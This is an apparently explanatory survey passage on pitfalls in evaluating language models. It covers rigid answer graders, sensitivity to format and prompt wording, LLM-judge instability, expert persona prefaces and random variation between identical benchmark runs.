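The first three rows are weaker evidence than they look because the two methods graded different outputs. On these multiple-choice benchmarks, the rules used the model's option probabilities, while the judge read its written reply. Probability scoring failed badly in one of Verma's MMLU tests and also depends on how the options are phrased. In *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026), scoring each option by its most probable paraphrase lowered accuracy by 1.9 points in one test and raised it by 4.0 in another. Gemma's results are therefore good evidence against probability scoring, but they don't show that a pattern-matching grader would have missed its written answers.

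The other two benchmarks allow a cleaner comparison because they are not multiple-choice. For NarrativeQA, which asks about stories, the rule counts the words that an answer shares with the reference, so "Fifty years" gets only half marks if the reference is "50 years". For MATH, the rule simplifies algebraic expressions and checks whether they are equivalent. It produced rankings as stable as the judge's, which suggests that a careful rule can grade reliably without a language model.

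#### Answers that the program cannot read

*Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) measured how often a grader could find an answer at all. The study used four models, seven question-answering tasks and five families of wrapper, the text around a question that sets the form of the answer. One asked only for the answer, one asked for JSON (a structured data format), two asked for labelled fields, and one asked for reasoning followed by an answer. The study collected 1,000 replies for each combination of model, task and wrapper, 140,000 in total.

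The Format Sensitivity Index is the range between a model's highest and lowest accuracy across wrappers. The table shows the index averaged over the seven tasks, and the corresponding range for the share of replies that the program could read, both in percentage points.

| Model | Range in accuracy | Range in readable replies |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 | 76.3 | 96.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Mistral-7B | 22.1 | 28.4 |
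| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.4 | 0.3 |

Phi-4 did worst with the JSON wrapper. It began 85.3% of its replies with a code fence, a marker that sets off a block of code. The program could read only 2.8% of the replies, and accuracy was 0.7%.

Across all 140 combinations, accuracy had a correlation of 0.825 with readability, the share of replies the grading program could read. After accounting for average differences between models, tasks and wrappers, Mehta found that readability explained 82% of the remaining variation in accuracy. Part of this link is automatic, because the program marked every unreadable reply wrong, so accuracy could never exceed the readable share. The argument that the differences come from grading also requires the unreadable replies to contain correct answers, which the regression cannot show. Some may have contained no answer, because Mehta capped replies at 24 tokens and a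 model that reasoned first could have reached the cap before answering.

Format may also affect the answers themselves. Mehta found that some wrappers raised accuracy even when the program could already read most of the replies.

#### Correct answers marked wrong

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence that rigid graders reject correct answers. They collected replies from 36 open-weight models on 15 tasks and graded each reply twice, once with search patterns and matching rules and once with a language model. Human annotators agreed with the language model's grades 97.5% of the time.

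The grading rules lowered Llama-3 70B's mathematics score by 30.4 points, 29.0 of them because the search pattern found no answer. Qwen-3 32B lost 23.8 points on multiple-choice questions because the program failed to match its answers to the key, although the pattern nearly always found an answer. The model fell about 18 places in the ranking of 36. Every model received the same required answer format, so the study shows how much a rigid grader can miss but not how much the loss changes with prompt wording.

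Newer commercial models have the same problem. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) tested models on puzzles from the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad. The grader compared answers line by line, so one missing line could make all the later answers count as wrong. Better answer extraction raised Claude Opus 4.8's score from 61.0 to 75.1 out of 100 and Gemini 3.6 Flash's from 49.6 to 56.4. GPT-5.6 Sol stayed at 52.2 and dropped from second place to third. The automatic score covered only 13 tasks, so a few badly formatted replies could change it a lot.

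### Differences that remain under better grading

For each benchmark, Hua and colleagues also had three people mark one model's answers to 50 questions under all 12 templates. Correctness was the same under every template for 73% of the questions overall, but for only 52% on GPQA Diamond. The other 27% of questions overall changed between right and wrong at least once, and a rigid automatic grader cannot be the reason because people did the marking. The results support a weaker conclusion than the researchers' claim that templates have minimal impact.

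The average score can still be stable, because gains on some questions cancel losses on others. On MATH, for example, rankings hardly changed between templates, yet correctness was the same under all 12 for only 68% of the sampled questions.

Some of these changes may be due to chance, since the model answered only once per template, but chance is unlikely to explain them all. In 11 of 12 settings in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), rewording a question changed whether the answer was correct more often than repeating the question did. Thakur and colleagues also measured their large losses with a lenient judge, which accepted "12", "twelve" and "a dozen" as the same answer.

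In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, to answer simple requests in exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. A program counted the words in the whole reply, so no answer had to be extracted. Replies had the right length 49.5% of the time when the instruction was "Answer using exactly eight words" (or another target number), and 28.9% of the time when it was "Avoid using any number of words other than eight". A second set of runs with the first instruction gave 49.2%, so random variation can hardly account for the 20-point gap.

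Negative phrasing is only part of the explanation. In a comparison of nine models, scores were also much lower with the positive wording "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly eight" than with the original wording, at 36.7% against 54.9%. Another version, "Use no word count except eight", reversed the order of 24.1% of model pairs and moved Claude Opus 4.8 from first place to fifth.

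These results show that prompt sensitivity is not purely a grading artefact. They provide less evidence about what models know, because the researchers reworded the instruction they were testing. An awkward instruction may lead a model to miscount its words without affecting its knowledge of chemistry.

### Judges are sensitive to wording too

An LLM judge's verdicts can also depend on how its prompt is worded. Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, gave five judge models five versions of each set of judging instructions, across 825 combinations of task, model and prompt. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Repeating an identical prompt at a temperature near zero gave 0.89. For reworded prompts, the paper's text reports 0.24, but the values in its results table average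 0.40.

Both figures are large drops, but random sampling can cause one just as large. Repeating an identical prompt at temperature 0.7 produced agreement of only 0.39.

The reworded instructions also affected which model came out ahead. When a judge rated the correctness of four models' answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension benchmark, rank positions changed in 43.3% of the comparisons between prompts. But that judge gave ratings from 1 to 5, whereas Hua and colleagues' judge only decided whether an answer matched. In the Prompt Lottery experiments, yes/no verdicts were much more consistent than ratings. The original prompt's result agreed with the majority of the five versions 94.7% of the time on yes/no tasks and 44.0% of the time on rating scales.

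Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, found a similar contrast across 25 judges after subtracting each judge's disagreement with itself on an identical prompt. In a direct response to *Flaw or Artifact?*, they argued that if a judge is used to remove a benchmark's prompt sensitivity, the judge's own sensitivity must be measured too. Rewording the instructions lowered agreement by 5.7 percentage points when judges decided whether a statement was true, and by 18.1 when they rated the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Reducing those ratings to high or low cut the loss to 7.4 points, so most of the extra instability came from the five-point scale.

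Even 5.7 points may be an overestimate for benchmark grading. The judges in that test had to work out whether a statement was true, while a benchmark judge is usually given the correct answer.

Evaluators normally keep the judge's instructions fixed while rewording the benchmark questions. This also weakens the objection to Hua and colleagues that judges are sensitive to their own prompts. With fixed instructions, the judge's errors can create a difference between two question wordings only if the judge makes more mistakes on the replies to one of them. Judge sensitivity is a bigger problem when two research groups compare scores obtained with different judging prompts.

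### Grading the same replies twice

An evaluator can measure how much of a difference comes from grading by saving the replies to both wordings and marking them all with a strict grader and a lenient one. In the example of 100 questions, suppose the strict scores are 80 and 68 and the lenient scores are 80 and 76. Both graders marked the same replies, so grading must account for 8 points of the 12-point drop. The other 4 points remain under the lenient grader. If the lenient scores had been 80 for both wordings, the whole drop would have come from the strict grading.

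*Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026) applies this method to Phi-4-Reasoning, a model that often failed to produce a final answer in the required form. The paper keeps the strict score as the official result and uses the lenient score only to separate wrong answers from answers the program could not extract.

If two graders disagree, people need to check a sample of responses to see which is right. A lenient grader may, for example, accept an answer that the tested model considered and then rejected. One compromise is to have a language model extract the answer but not judge it. In *Reasoning Gets Harder for LLMs Inside A Dialogue* (2026), a model used this way extracted answers with 95% to 99% accuracy, depending on the task.

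Regrading also cannot show whether the wording or chance caused the remaining 4-point drop, and it cannot recover an answer the model never gave. A wrapper that allows only a final number may stop a model from working through a problem it could otherwise solve, and both graders will then correctly mark its answer wrong.

### Whether a format failure is a lack of ability

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues consider following a format an important ability in its own right, but argue that it should not distort measurements of knowledge or reasoning. Their position suits a benchmark such as GPQA Diamond, whose readers want to know how much science a model can do, because a code fence around the right answer is not evidence of that ability or its absence.

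The same code fence may be a serious fault for a company whose software reads the model's output, because it can make the program fail. Mehta's JSON wrapper explicitly ruled out this kind of formatting, so Phi-4 did not follow its instructions. But several of Hua and colleagues' templates end with just "Response:" or "Your response:". A model that replies to one of these with the text of an option instead of its label has not broken any rule, so marking it wrong is a grading error.

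When format failures count as wrong answers, teams can also raise their scores by fixing the formatting. In the linguistics challenge, the organisers' baseline scored 9.4, and the best entry scored 19.8 with the same 14-billion-parameter model. Sánchez and colleagues credit decoding and output handling for such gains. The best entry was more useful than the baseline, but its higher score is poor evidence that the underlying model had become better at linguistics.

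Mehta recommends reporting accuracy separately from the share of replies that the grading program can read, which lets readers decide how much the format matters to them. Accuracy should still cover every question, so a more lenient grader or a person should mark the replies that the program could not read. Leaving those replies out could inflate the score if models break the format more often on hard questions.

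## Telling the model that it is an expert

Prompting guides often advise users to add a persona preface, which gives the model a role that fits the question, such as "You are a leading astronomer" for the planet question. The preface doesn't change the correct answer, so an evaluator can measure its effect on the score as with any other change to the prompt.

A pure persona preface contains only an identity. It has no task instruction, such as "Answer the following question about the Solar System", and no format instruction, such as "End with 'Answer:' and a letter". It also has no added facts, such as "Gas giants spin faster than rocky planets", which would help anyone choose between Jupiter and Earth.

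The prefaces in published experiments often combine an expert role with instructions or facts. *ExpertPrompting* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) had GPT-3.5 describe an ideal expert for each request. When the request was to explain the structure of an atom, GPT-3.5 described a physicist who knew about a "central nucleus containing protons and neutrons" and about electrons in shells, which is most of the answer. *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (Hu, Rostami and Thomason, 2026) used a mathematician preface that warns about sign errors and a data-extraction preface that mentions tables and JSON. If a preface like these raises a score, the cause could be the role, the instructions or the facts.

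Persona prefaces also differ from one another in four main ways.

- **Expertise.** The role can be an expert, a neutral figure such as "a person", or someone likely to do badly, such as "a careless student".
- **Match.** An astronomer fits the planet question and a lawyer does not.
- **Length.** Hu and colleagues wrote each of their personas at about 5, 75 and 150 tokens. The shortest mathematician preface is just "You are a mathematician."
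- **Placement.** The preface can go in the system prompt, where it may replace the developer's default text, or in the user prompt with the question.

### Why an expert role might help

*Prompt Design and Engineering* (2024), a survey of prompting methods, makes the usual claim that expert prompts increase the factual accuracy and depth of a model's answers. The argument for this claim has three premises.

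1. Models learn from text of uneven quality. A medical question may appear in the training data with a doctor's answer in one place and a stranger's confident mistake in another.
2. Without a preface, a model does not aim for the best of this text. It learned to predict likely text, and the likeliest answer is not always the one an expert would give.
3. An expert role shifts the model towards the better answers.

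A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a model's expert-like answers are right 90% of the time and its other answers 50% of the time, and let w be the share of its answers that are expert-like:

`accuracy = w × 0.9 + (1 − w) × 0.5`

If w is 0.3 without a preface, accuracy is 62%. A preface that raised w to 0.8 would raise accuracy to 82%.

Training text is uneven, and there is good evidence that giving a model a role can change the quality of its output. *In-Context Impersonation Reveals Large Language Models' Strengths and Biases* (Salewski, Alaniz and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment in which ChatGPT described car models as people of different ages would. An image-recognition model then had to identify photographs of the cars from the descriptions alone. Its accuracy was about 4% when ChatGPT played a two-year-old and 54.9% when ChatGPT played a 20-year-old.

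The weak point of this argument is its assumption that a model isn't already tuned to give good answers. Before releasing a chatbot, developers train it to predict text, then train it further on example answers and on ratings that reward accuracy and helpfulness. This further training should raise w before a user types anything. If w is already 0.95, accuracy is 88%, and even a perfect preface can raise it only to 90%, because a role does not supply knowledge that the model lacks.

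An expert role could even lower w. Real experts rarely begin an answer by praising their own expertise, so a preface that does so may resemble fiction or advertising more than a textbook. We therefore can't tell from the argument whether an expert role would raise or lower w.

### The early studies

The first results were encouraging. Salewski and colleagues gave MMLU questions to Vicuna-13B, a small open model, and asked which option it would choose if it were a particular person. It did best as an expert in the exact subject, less well as an expert in a related subject, and worst as an expert in an unrelated field. But the experiment had no condition without a persona, only neutral roles such as "student" and "average person". The gap between a physicist and a lawyer on a physics question could therefore mean that the physicist role raises accuracy or that the lawyer role lowers it.

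Xu and colleagues compared expert prefaces with no preface by having GPT-4 judge 500 pairs of answers from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 chose the expert version in 48.5% of cases and the plain version in 23%. The expert answers were also longer, averaging 138 words against 108. The researchers did not measure how many answers were correct. *A Looming Replication Crisis in Evaluating Behavior in Language Models?* (2024) tested the same technique on reasoning benchmarks and found an average accuracy gain of only 1%, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.21). The two results are compatible, since a judge can choose an answer that is no more correct than the other.

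Kong, Zhao and colleagues (2023) reported the largest gains, in *Better Zero-Shot Reasoning with Role-Play Prompting*. They told the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 that it was, for example, an excellent mathematics teacher, and included in the prompt a reply in which it accepted the role. Accuracy rose on 10 of 12 benchmarks and stayed about the same on the other two. On puzzles that involve joining the last letters of several words, it rose from 23.8% to 84.2%.

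Much of that 60-point gain probably came from written reasoning. On the letter puzzle, the model normally answered with little or no working, but with the teacher preface it worked through the words one at a time. Kong and colleagues describe role play as an implicit trigger for a chain of thought. Adding "Let's think step by step" also raised the score, to 53.2%. The gains were largest on the three benchmarks where the model did not reason by default. On GSM8K, where it did, the teacher role raised accuracy from 76.0% to 78.2%, while the step-by-step sentence raised it to 79.6%. The preface for the letter puzzle also described the task, so it did not test the persona alone.

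Kong and colleagues then tried different roles on AQuA, a set of algebra problems, and SVAMP, a set of simpler arithmetic problems.

| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 75.3% |
| Mathematics teacher | 63.8% | 83.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% | 82.3% |
| Police officer | 59.8% | 82.3% |
| Farmer | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| Doctor | 56.3% | 74.4% |
| Writer | 55.5% | 82.0% |
| Careless student | 51.6% | 68.7% |
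| Mathematics beginner | 45.3% | 72.9% |

The low scores in the last two rows support the premise that roles change the quality of answers. But the police officer and farmer roles scored almost the same as the mathematician role, so mathematical expertise can't explain most of the improvement. Small details of the text mattered too. The AQuA score rose from 61.4% to 63.8% when a cheerful sentence about exploring the wonders of mathematics together was added to the end of the teacher's opening reply.

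#### A test of 162 roles

Zheng, Pei and colleagues (2023), in *When "A Helpful Assistant" Is Not Really Helpful*, made the comparison that Salewski and colleagues had left out, in a much larger study. They tested 162 roles on nine open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, using 2,410 MMLU questions from 26 subjects. Of the roles, 112 were occupations and most of the rest were relationships, such as mother or friend. Some prompts assigned the role to the model ("You are a lawyer") and others assigned it to the person the model was talking to ("You are talking to a lawyer").

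None of the roles was significantly better than giving the model no role, and some were worse. Matching the role to the subject helped, but only by an estimated 0.4 percentage points of accuracy, which is far too little to detect with the 198 questions in GPQA Diamond. Telling the model who it was talking to worked slightly better than telling it who it was. The argument for expert prefaces gives no reason to expect this, because it concerns the model's expertise, not the listener's.

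Model size made no consistent difference. More roles lowered accuracy in Llama-3-70B than in Llama-3-8B, while Qwen2.5 was insensitive to all 162 roles at both 7 and 72 billion parameters. Training may already have brought Qwen close to its best answers, or the roles may not have affected its answers at all.

Zheng and colleagues also found that picking the best role for each question would raise accuracy substantially. This is weaker evidence for personas than it sounds, because with 162 attempts at a four-option question, at least one role is likely to be right whenever the answers vary, and you need the answer key to know which one. When the researchers tried to predict the best role in advance, most of their methods barely beat choosing one at random.

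Luz de Araujo and Roth (2024), in *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?*, compared 162 personas with 30 paraphrases of "a helpful assistant" on seven models. The personas produced more variation than the paraphrases for every model and data set. In *Principled Personas* (2025), expert personas often improved performance or made no difference, and occasionally lowered it. Irrelevant details such as a name or a favourite colour frequently lowered performance, even in the largest models tested.

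### The PRISM study

Hu and colleagues tried to explain why the earlier results conflicted. Their study is known as PRISM, after a training method it also proposes. They tested three instruction-tuned models (Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B), the larger Mixtral-8x7B, and two reasoning-distilled models, trained on reasoning written by the much larger DeepSeek-R1. Eight of the 12 personas were experts matched to the eight categories of MT-Bench, such as writing and coding. The other four were a critic, a safety monitor, a helpful assistant and a compliant assistant.

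#### Accuracy on MMLU

In the main comparison, accuracy on MMLU was 71.6% without a persona, 68.0% with the shortest personas and 66.3% with the longest. These figures appear to be for Qwen2.5-7B rather than an average across models, since the no-persona figure closely matches that model's baseline in the paper's individual results. The table shows the results for each model, including the average over all 12 personas, which serves as a random-persona control.

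| Model | No persona | Matched persona | Average persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.7% | 69.0% | 66.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 59.8% | 58.4% | 58.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 68.4% | 46.3% | 49.1% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 53.1% | 50.5% | 49.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 52.6% | 34.4% | 35.1% |

All five models lost between 1.4 and 22.1 points of accuracy. Matching the persona to the subject made no consistent difference. The matched persona did better than the average persona for two models, worse for two and the same for one.

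Hu and colleagues conclude that expert personas make models worse at recalling knowledge, and suggest that a persona puts the model into an instruction-following mode that interferes with recall. They did not test this mechanism, and their scoring method may explain some of the result. They used probability scoring instead of marking written answers, and Verma found that probability scoring can fail badly when replies do not reliably begin with an answer letter. With the matched persona, Llama's accuracy on social science questions fell from 77.3% to 21.8%, below the 25% expected from guessing. Worse recall alone should not push accuracy below chance. Marking written answers to the same questions would show how much of the loss was real.

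None of the eight experts fitted MMLU's social sciences or miscellaneous groups, so the researchers used the helpful assistant persona for both. In the results for individual models, all of Qwen's loss came from these two groups. The STEM and humanities experts didn't change its scores, although the paper's text describes losses in all four subject groups.

Some of Llama's loss may come from removing its default system prompt. Leaving the system prompt empty lowered its accuracy from 68.4% to 64.0%. An evaluator who puts a persona in the system prompt should therefore compare it with both an empty system prompt and the default.

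#### Ratings on MT-Bench

On MT-Bench, a larger Qwen model rated the replies from 1 to 10. In the main comparison, long expert personas raised the ratings for extraction by 0.65, STEM by 0.60 and reasoning by 0.40, and also raised those for writing and roleplay. They lowered coding by 0.65, humanities by 0.20 and mathematics by 0.10. The changes for individual models are less consistent.

| Category | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
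|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.60 |
| Roleplay | +0.10 | +1.08 | −1.55 |
| Reasoning | +0.40 | +0.50 | −1.55 |
| Extraction | +0.20 | +1.65 | −2.73 |
| STEM | +0.60 | +0.47 | −0.95 |
| Mathematics | −0.15 | −0.17 | −2.95 |
| Coding | −0.65 | −1.15 | −1.65 |
| Humanities | −0.85 | −0.33 | −0.65 |

Each category has only ten questions, and many of these changes are within the margins of error. Qwen's coding rating, for example, was 7.40 ± 0.58 without a persona and 6.75 ± 1.0 with one. Mistral's ratings fell with a persona in every category, but its baseline looks suspiciously high. Without a persona, it outscored Qwen in all eight categories, despite scoring 12 points lower on MMLU.

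Hu and colleagues explain this pattern by proposing that personas hurt abilities that a model learns from predicting text, such as recalling facts and using logic, and help those it learns later, such as adjusting tone, following a format and refusing harmful requests. The safety results fit this explanation well. A long safety-monitor persona raised the refusal rate on JailbreakBench, a set of prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, from 53.2% to 70.9%. The shortest version raised it by about half as much.

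The explanation fits the other results less well. The paper lists reasoning among the abilities that come from predicting text, but attributes the gain in the reasoning category to better formatting. The researchers sorted the categories after seeing which ones had improved, so the explanation needs a test on new tasks.

In one of their examples, adding a persona did make the answer worse. Asked for the probability of rolling a total of at least 3 with two dice, Mistral correctly answered 35/36. With the mathematician preface, it counted nine ways of rolling less than 3, when there is only one.

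#### Does the expertise matter?

Every persona, whatever its subject, raised the reasoning-distilled models' ratings for reasoning, coding and STEM. The table shows the average ratings of the two models.

| Category | No persona | Average persona | Matched expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 5.55 | 6.26 | 6.53 |
| Coding | 5.40 | 6.23 | 6.43 |
| STEM | 6.07 | 6.46 | 6.30 |

Most of the gain therefore did not depend on the persona's expertise. Over all eight categories, the average persona scored 6.74 and the matched expert 6.73, both barely above the 6.65 without a persona. Matching was no more reliable in the three instruction-tuned models, where the expert beat the average persona in only 8 of the 24 combinations of model and category.

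Hu and colleagues attribute the gains in the distilled models to the extra text, which they think activates the reasoning that the models learned from DeepSeek-R1. Their control used a random persona, so it can't show whether the gains came from the extra text or from having any persona at all. Testing a neutral passage of the same length would separate these explanations. Kong and colleagues tested prompt length with GPT-3.5 and report that longer prompts did not account for their gains.

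The effect of persona length on MMLU is also hard to interpret, because the 150-token personas contain more instructions than the 5-token ones as well as more words. Llama gained more and lost less when the persona was in the system prompt, but placement made little difference for Qwen and Mixtral.

The study is named after its method, which is meant to keep the gains and avoid the losses. The model answers practice questions with and without a persona, judges which answer is better, and is trained to imitate the persona's answer only where that answer was better. A small added component then determines whether to apply this training to each new question. On Qwen, the method kept MMLU accuracy at 71.7% and raised the average MT-Bench rating from 7.56 to 7.76. On the two distilled models, the component used the original model for more than 97% of questions.

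Apart from Mixtral, the models in this study have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, so the effects may differ in size in commercial systems. Even the most harmful of Brittlebench's additions, which included a persona, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by less than two points.

### Depth, clarity and unsupported details

People also give models expert roles when they want advice, explanations or documents, which have no answer key. For *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (May 2026), Xiao, Liu and colleagues wrote 1,140 open-ended questions covering 38 expert roles in medicine, psychology, finance, law, science and technology. GPT-4o mini answered each question under four conditions. Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not told the condition behind each answer, rated the answers from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The table shows three of the qualities and the average of all six.

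| Preface | Accuracy | Depth | Clarity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.05 | 3.64 | 4.90 | 4.39 |
| General expert | 4.05 | 3.82 | 4.72 | 4.37 |
| Role chosen by text similarity | 3.99 | 3.90 | 4.51 | 4.35 |
| Role chosen by similarity, then by a model | 4.01 | 3.92 | 4.55 | 4.38 |

The averages are almost identical because the answers gained about as much in depth as they lost in clarity. The specialised role prompts were designed to encourage professional terminology, which explains some of this trade-off. Accuracy did not improve, although here it was rated by a judge rather than measured against known answers.

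Whether a role helped depended on the kind of question. When the question asked for advice, such as what to do about chest pain when climbing stairs, the best role condition scored 4.40 and the plain prompt 4.38. When it asked for an explanation, such as how higher interest rates bring down inflation, the plain prompt scored higher, 4.44 to 4.33. The role-based answers tended to include more caveats and structured recommendations, which may be useful to someone with chest pain but get in the way of a simple explanation.

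#### Paired conversations with and without a role

*How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2026) started from real conversations in which users had given a chatbot a role. The researchers made two versions of each request, one with the role and one without, and added the same precise constraints to both, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. A model playing the user then continued each conversation for up to five turns. A program checked the constraints, and Qwen3.5-397B judged the other qualities against yes/no checklists that did not mention the role.

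The table shows how the role changed the scores of five of the eight models, in percentage points of each scale.

| Model | Expert depth | Complete procedures | Avoiding unsupported specifics | Meeting constraints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +19.3 | +16.1 | −0.7 | −28.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +10.5 | +3.9 | −1.6 | −29.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | +7.7 | +10.2 | +0.9 | −20.1 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | +1.0 | +3.8 | −0.8 | −30.1 |
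| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.2 | −4.7 | −1.0 | −17.0 |

The drop in compliance with constraints is the strongest result, because it appeared in all eight models and did not depend on a judge's opinion. Longer answers don't explain it, since adjusting for length barely changed the estimate. Compliance fell most for constraints that apply throughout a reply, such as forbidden words and length limits, and less for titles and section labels. Ji and colleagues suggest that the tendency to produce expert content competes with such constraints, but they did not test this directly. On a benchmark with a strict answer format, a preface with this effect could lower the score even if the model's knowledge were unchanged.

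Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model that did not improve when given an expert role. Its answers became no deeper, and its procedures became less complete. An expert role may add little to a model that already answers like an expert, but one model is not enough to establish this.

#### What counts as an unsupported specific

The fourth column in the table measures whether an answer avoids concrete details that nothing in the prompt or conversation supports. These include citations, statistics, web addresses, quotations and the names of people or institutions. The judge did not look anything up, so a real study that the model remembered correctly could count against it. The column therefore shows how often readers receive details they would need to check, not how often the model fabricates them.

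When given a role, Qwen3.5-397B failed on this measure in 7.3% of its answers. Ji and colleagues sorted the 321 failures by hand and found that 32.7% were statistics and 25.2% were named people or institutions. They call this pattern "authoritative specificity", in which precise details make an answer look more expert.

Most models did slightly worse on this measure when given a role, but their answers were also longer, which left more room for unsupported details. When the researchers adjusted for length in the four Qwen models, the difference was no longer significant. This suggests that a role does not make each sentence less reliable. The reader still has more unsupported details to deal with, however, because the role made the answers longer.

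The gains in depth and completeness shrank after the same adjustment but remained significant. Among pairs of similar length, the gain in depth was 0.46 points on the five-point scale, down from 0.97.

### When a judge rewards expert style

A persona can raise a judge's ratings without producing more correct answers. Suppose a judge's average rating depends on correctness and on how much the answers sound like an expert, with both measured from 0 to 1:

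`rating = 3 + 4 × correctness + 2 × expert style`

If 70% of the plain answers are correct and their style scores 0.2, the average rating is 6.2. A persona that lowers correctness to 65% but increases the style score to 0.7 raises the average rating to 7.0. The rating rises by 0.8 even though the model makes more mistakes.

Something like this may have happened with Qwen2.5-7B in the PRISM study. The STEM expert persona raised the model's MT-Bench rating for STEM from 7.95 to 8.55, but its accuracy on MMLU's STEM questions was 68.3% with and without the persona. The two benchmarks test different things, so this comparison is only suggestive. Hu and colleagues say that the persona adds no knowledge but steers the model towards a structure that the judge expects.

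Ji and colleagues checked how much their results depended on the judge by having four models score the same 200 pairs of answers with the same checklists. The table shows how much the role changed the answers, according to each judge's scores on the five-point scale.

| Judge | Expert depth | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | +0.35 | +0.08 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | +0.37 | +0.02 |
| GPT-5.4 | +0.28 | −0.07 |
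| Claude Opus 4.8 | +0.05 | −0.15 |

All four judges rated the answers as at least slightly deeper, but they disagreed on whether the answers had become more or less correct. An evaluator using only Qwen would have reported a small improvement in correctness, while one using only Claude would have reported a decline. Human annotators agreed with the Qwen judge about as often as they agreed with one another, so the disagreement between models does not mean that Qwen's scores are arbitrary. But it makes a small gain in judged correctness poor evidence that a persona works.

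Better style can be a benefit. In one of PRISM's examples, Qwen drafted an email asking a supervisor for feedback on a financial report. With a professional-writer persona, it added a subject line and listed the points to comment on, and the judge's rating rose from 7 to 9. A person sending that email might agree with the judge. But for a question about dice or planets, the evaluator should mark the answer against the key and rate the style separately.

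## Random differences between identical runs

Two runs of the same benchmark on the same model, with the same prompts, settings and grader, usually give different scores. The more obvious cause is sampling at temperatures above zero. The other is tiny rounding errors in the model's calculations, which make outputs vary even at temperature zero. An evaluator can estimate the noise from sampling with a short formula, but the effect of rounding depends on details of the hardware and server that users rarely see.

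### How much noise sampling adds

Suppose a model has a probability p_i of answering item i correctly on any one attempt, and its attempts are independent. Over N items, the standard deviation of the score between runs is:

`SD = sqrt(sum_i p_i(1 − p_i)) / N`

An item adds the most noise when p_i is 0.5, and none when the model always or never gets it right.

Two models with nearly the same expected score can differ in how much their scores vary between identical runs. Suppose Model A has a 0.7 probability of answering each of the 198 GPQA Diamond questions correctly. Its expected score is 70%, with a standard deviation of sqrt(198 × 0.21) / 198, or 3.3 points. Model B always answers 119 questions correctly, always gets 39 wrong, and has even odds on each of the other 40. Its expected score is 70.2%, but only those 40 questions add noise, so its standard deviation is sqrt(40 × 0.25) / 198,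 or 1.6 points, about half of Model A's.

A single run can't distinguish these cases. The usual error bar, sqrt(p(1 − p)/N), uses only the overall score p and gives 3.3 points for both models. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) splits this total into prediction noise, which is the variation between runs on the same questions, and data noise, which is the variation between equally good sets of questions. Model B has 1.6 points of prediction noise and 2.8 of data noise, which combine to 3.3 because their variances add. More runs reduce only the prediction noise.

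The average score can be very stable even when individual answers are not. In *The Non-Determinism of Small LLMs*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2025) ran models ten times on MMLU-Redux, a corrected subset of MMLU, and counted an answer as consistent if the model chose the same letter in at least nine of the ten runs.

| Model | Temperature | Average accuracy | SD between runs (points) | Questions answered consistently |
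|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3 | 59.0% | 0.4 | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1.0 | 42.8% | 0.6 | 11% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.3 | 80.5% | 0.1 | 98% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 1.0 | 80.5% | 0.1 | 94% |

At temperature 1.0, Llama-3-8B gave the same answer in every run to only about one question in nine, but its score hardly changed between runs because thousands of changed answers nearly cancelled out. The higher temperature also lowered its accuracy by 16 points, since random sampling often picked a worse answer than its best guess. The larger model was much less affected, probably because it gave most of its chosen answers a probability close to 1.

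### A test with 30 questions

A small benchmark has too few questions for the changes to cancel out. AIME'24, the 2024 edition of an American mathematics competition for school students, has 30 problems, so each answer is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters on AIME'24. They ran each model 20 times and changed only the random seed, the number that determines the software's sequence of random draws.

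The paper reports standard deviations of 5 to 15 points across seeds. The 15-point figure is probably the gap between the best and worst runs. On AIME'24, even a model with a 50% chance of solving each problem would have a standard deviation of only 9.1 points, and the largest value in the paper's main results, which use ten seeds, is 8.9.

One of the models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, averaged 28.7% with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, or about one and a half problems. If every problem had been equally hard for it, the standard deviation would have been 8.3 points, so some problems must have been much easier for it than others, as with Model B. Even so, two runs would differ by 6.8 points or more about a third of the time.

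A difference that large can easily be mistaken for progress. Several teams had trained this model further with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, and the Open-RS team had reported gains of 10% to 15% on mathematics benchmarks. When Hochlehnert and colleagues averaged ten runs of each model, the three Open-RS models scored 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7% on AIME'24, and none was significantly better than the original. DeepScaleR, which was trained from the same original model, scored 37.0%, and it also improved on other benchmarks.

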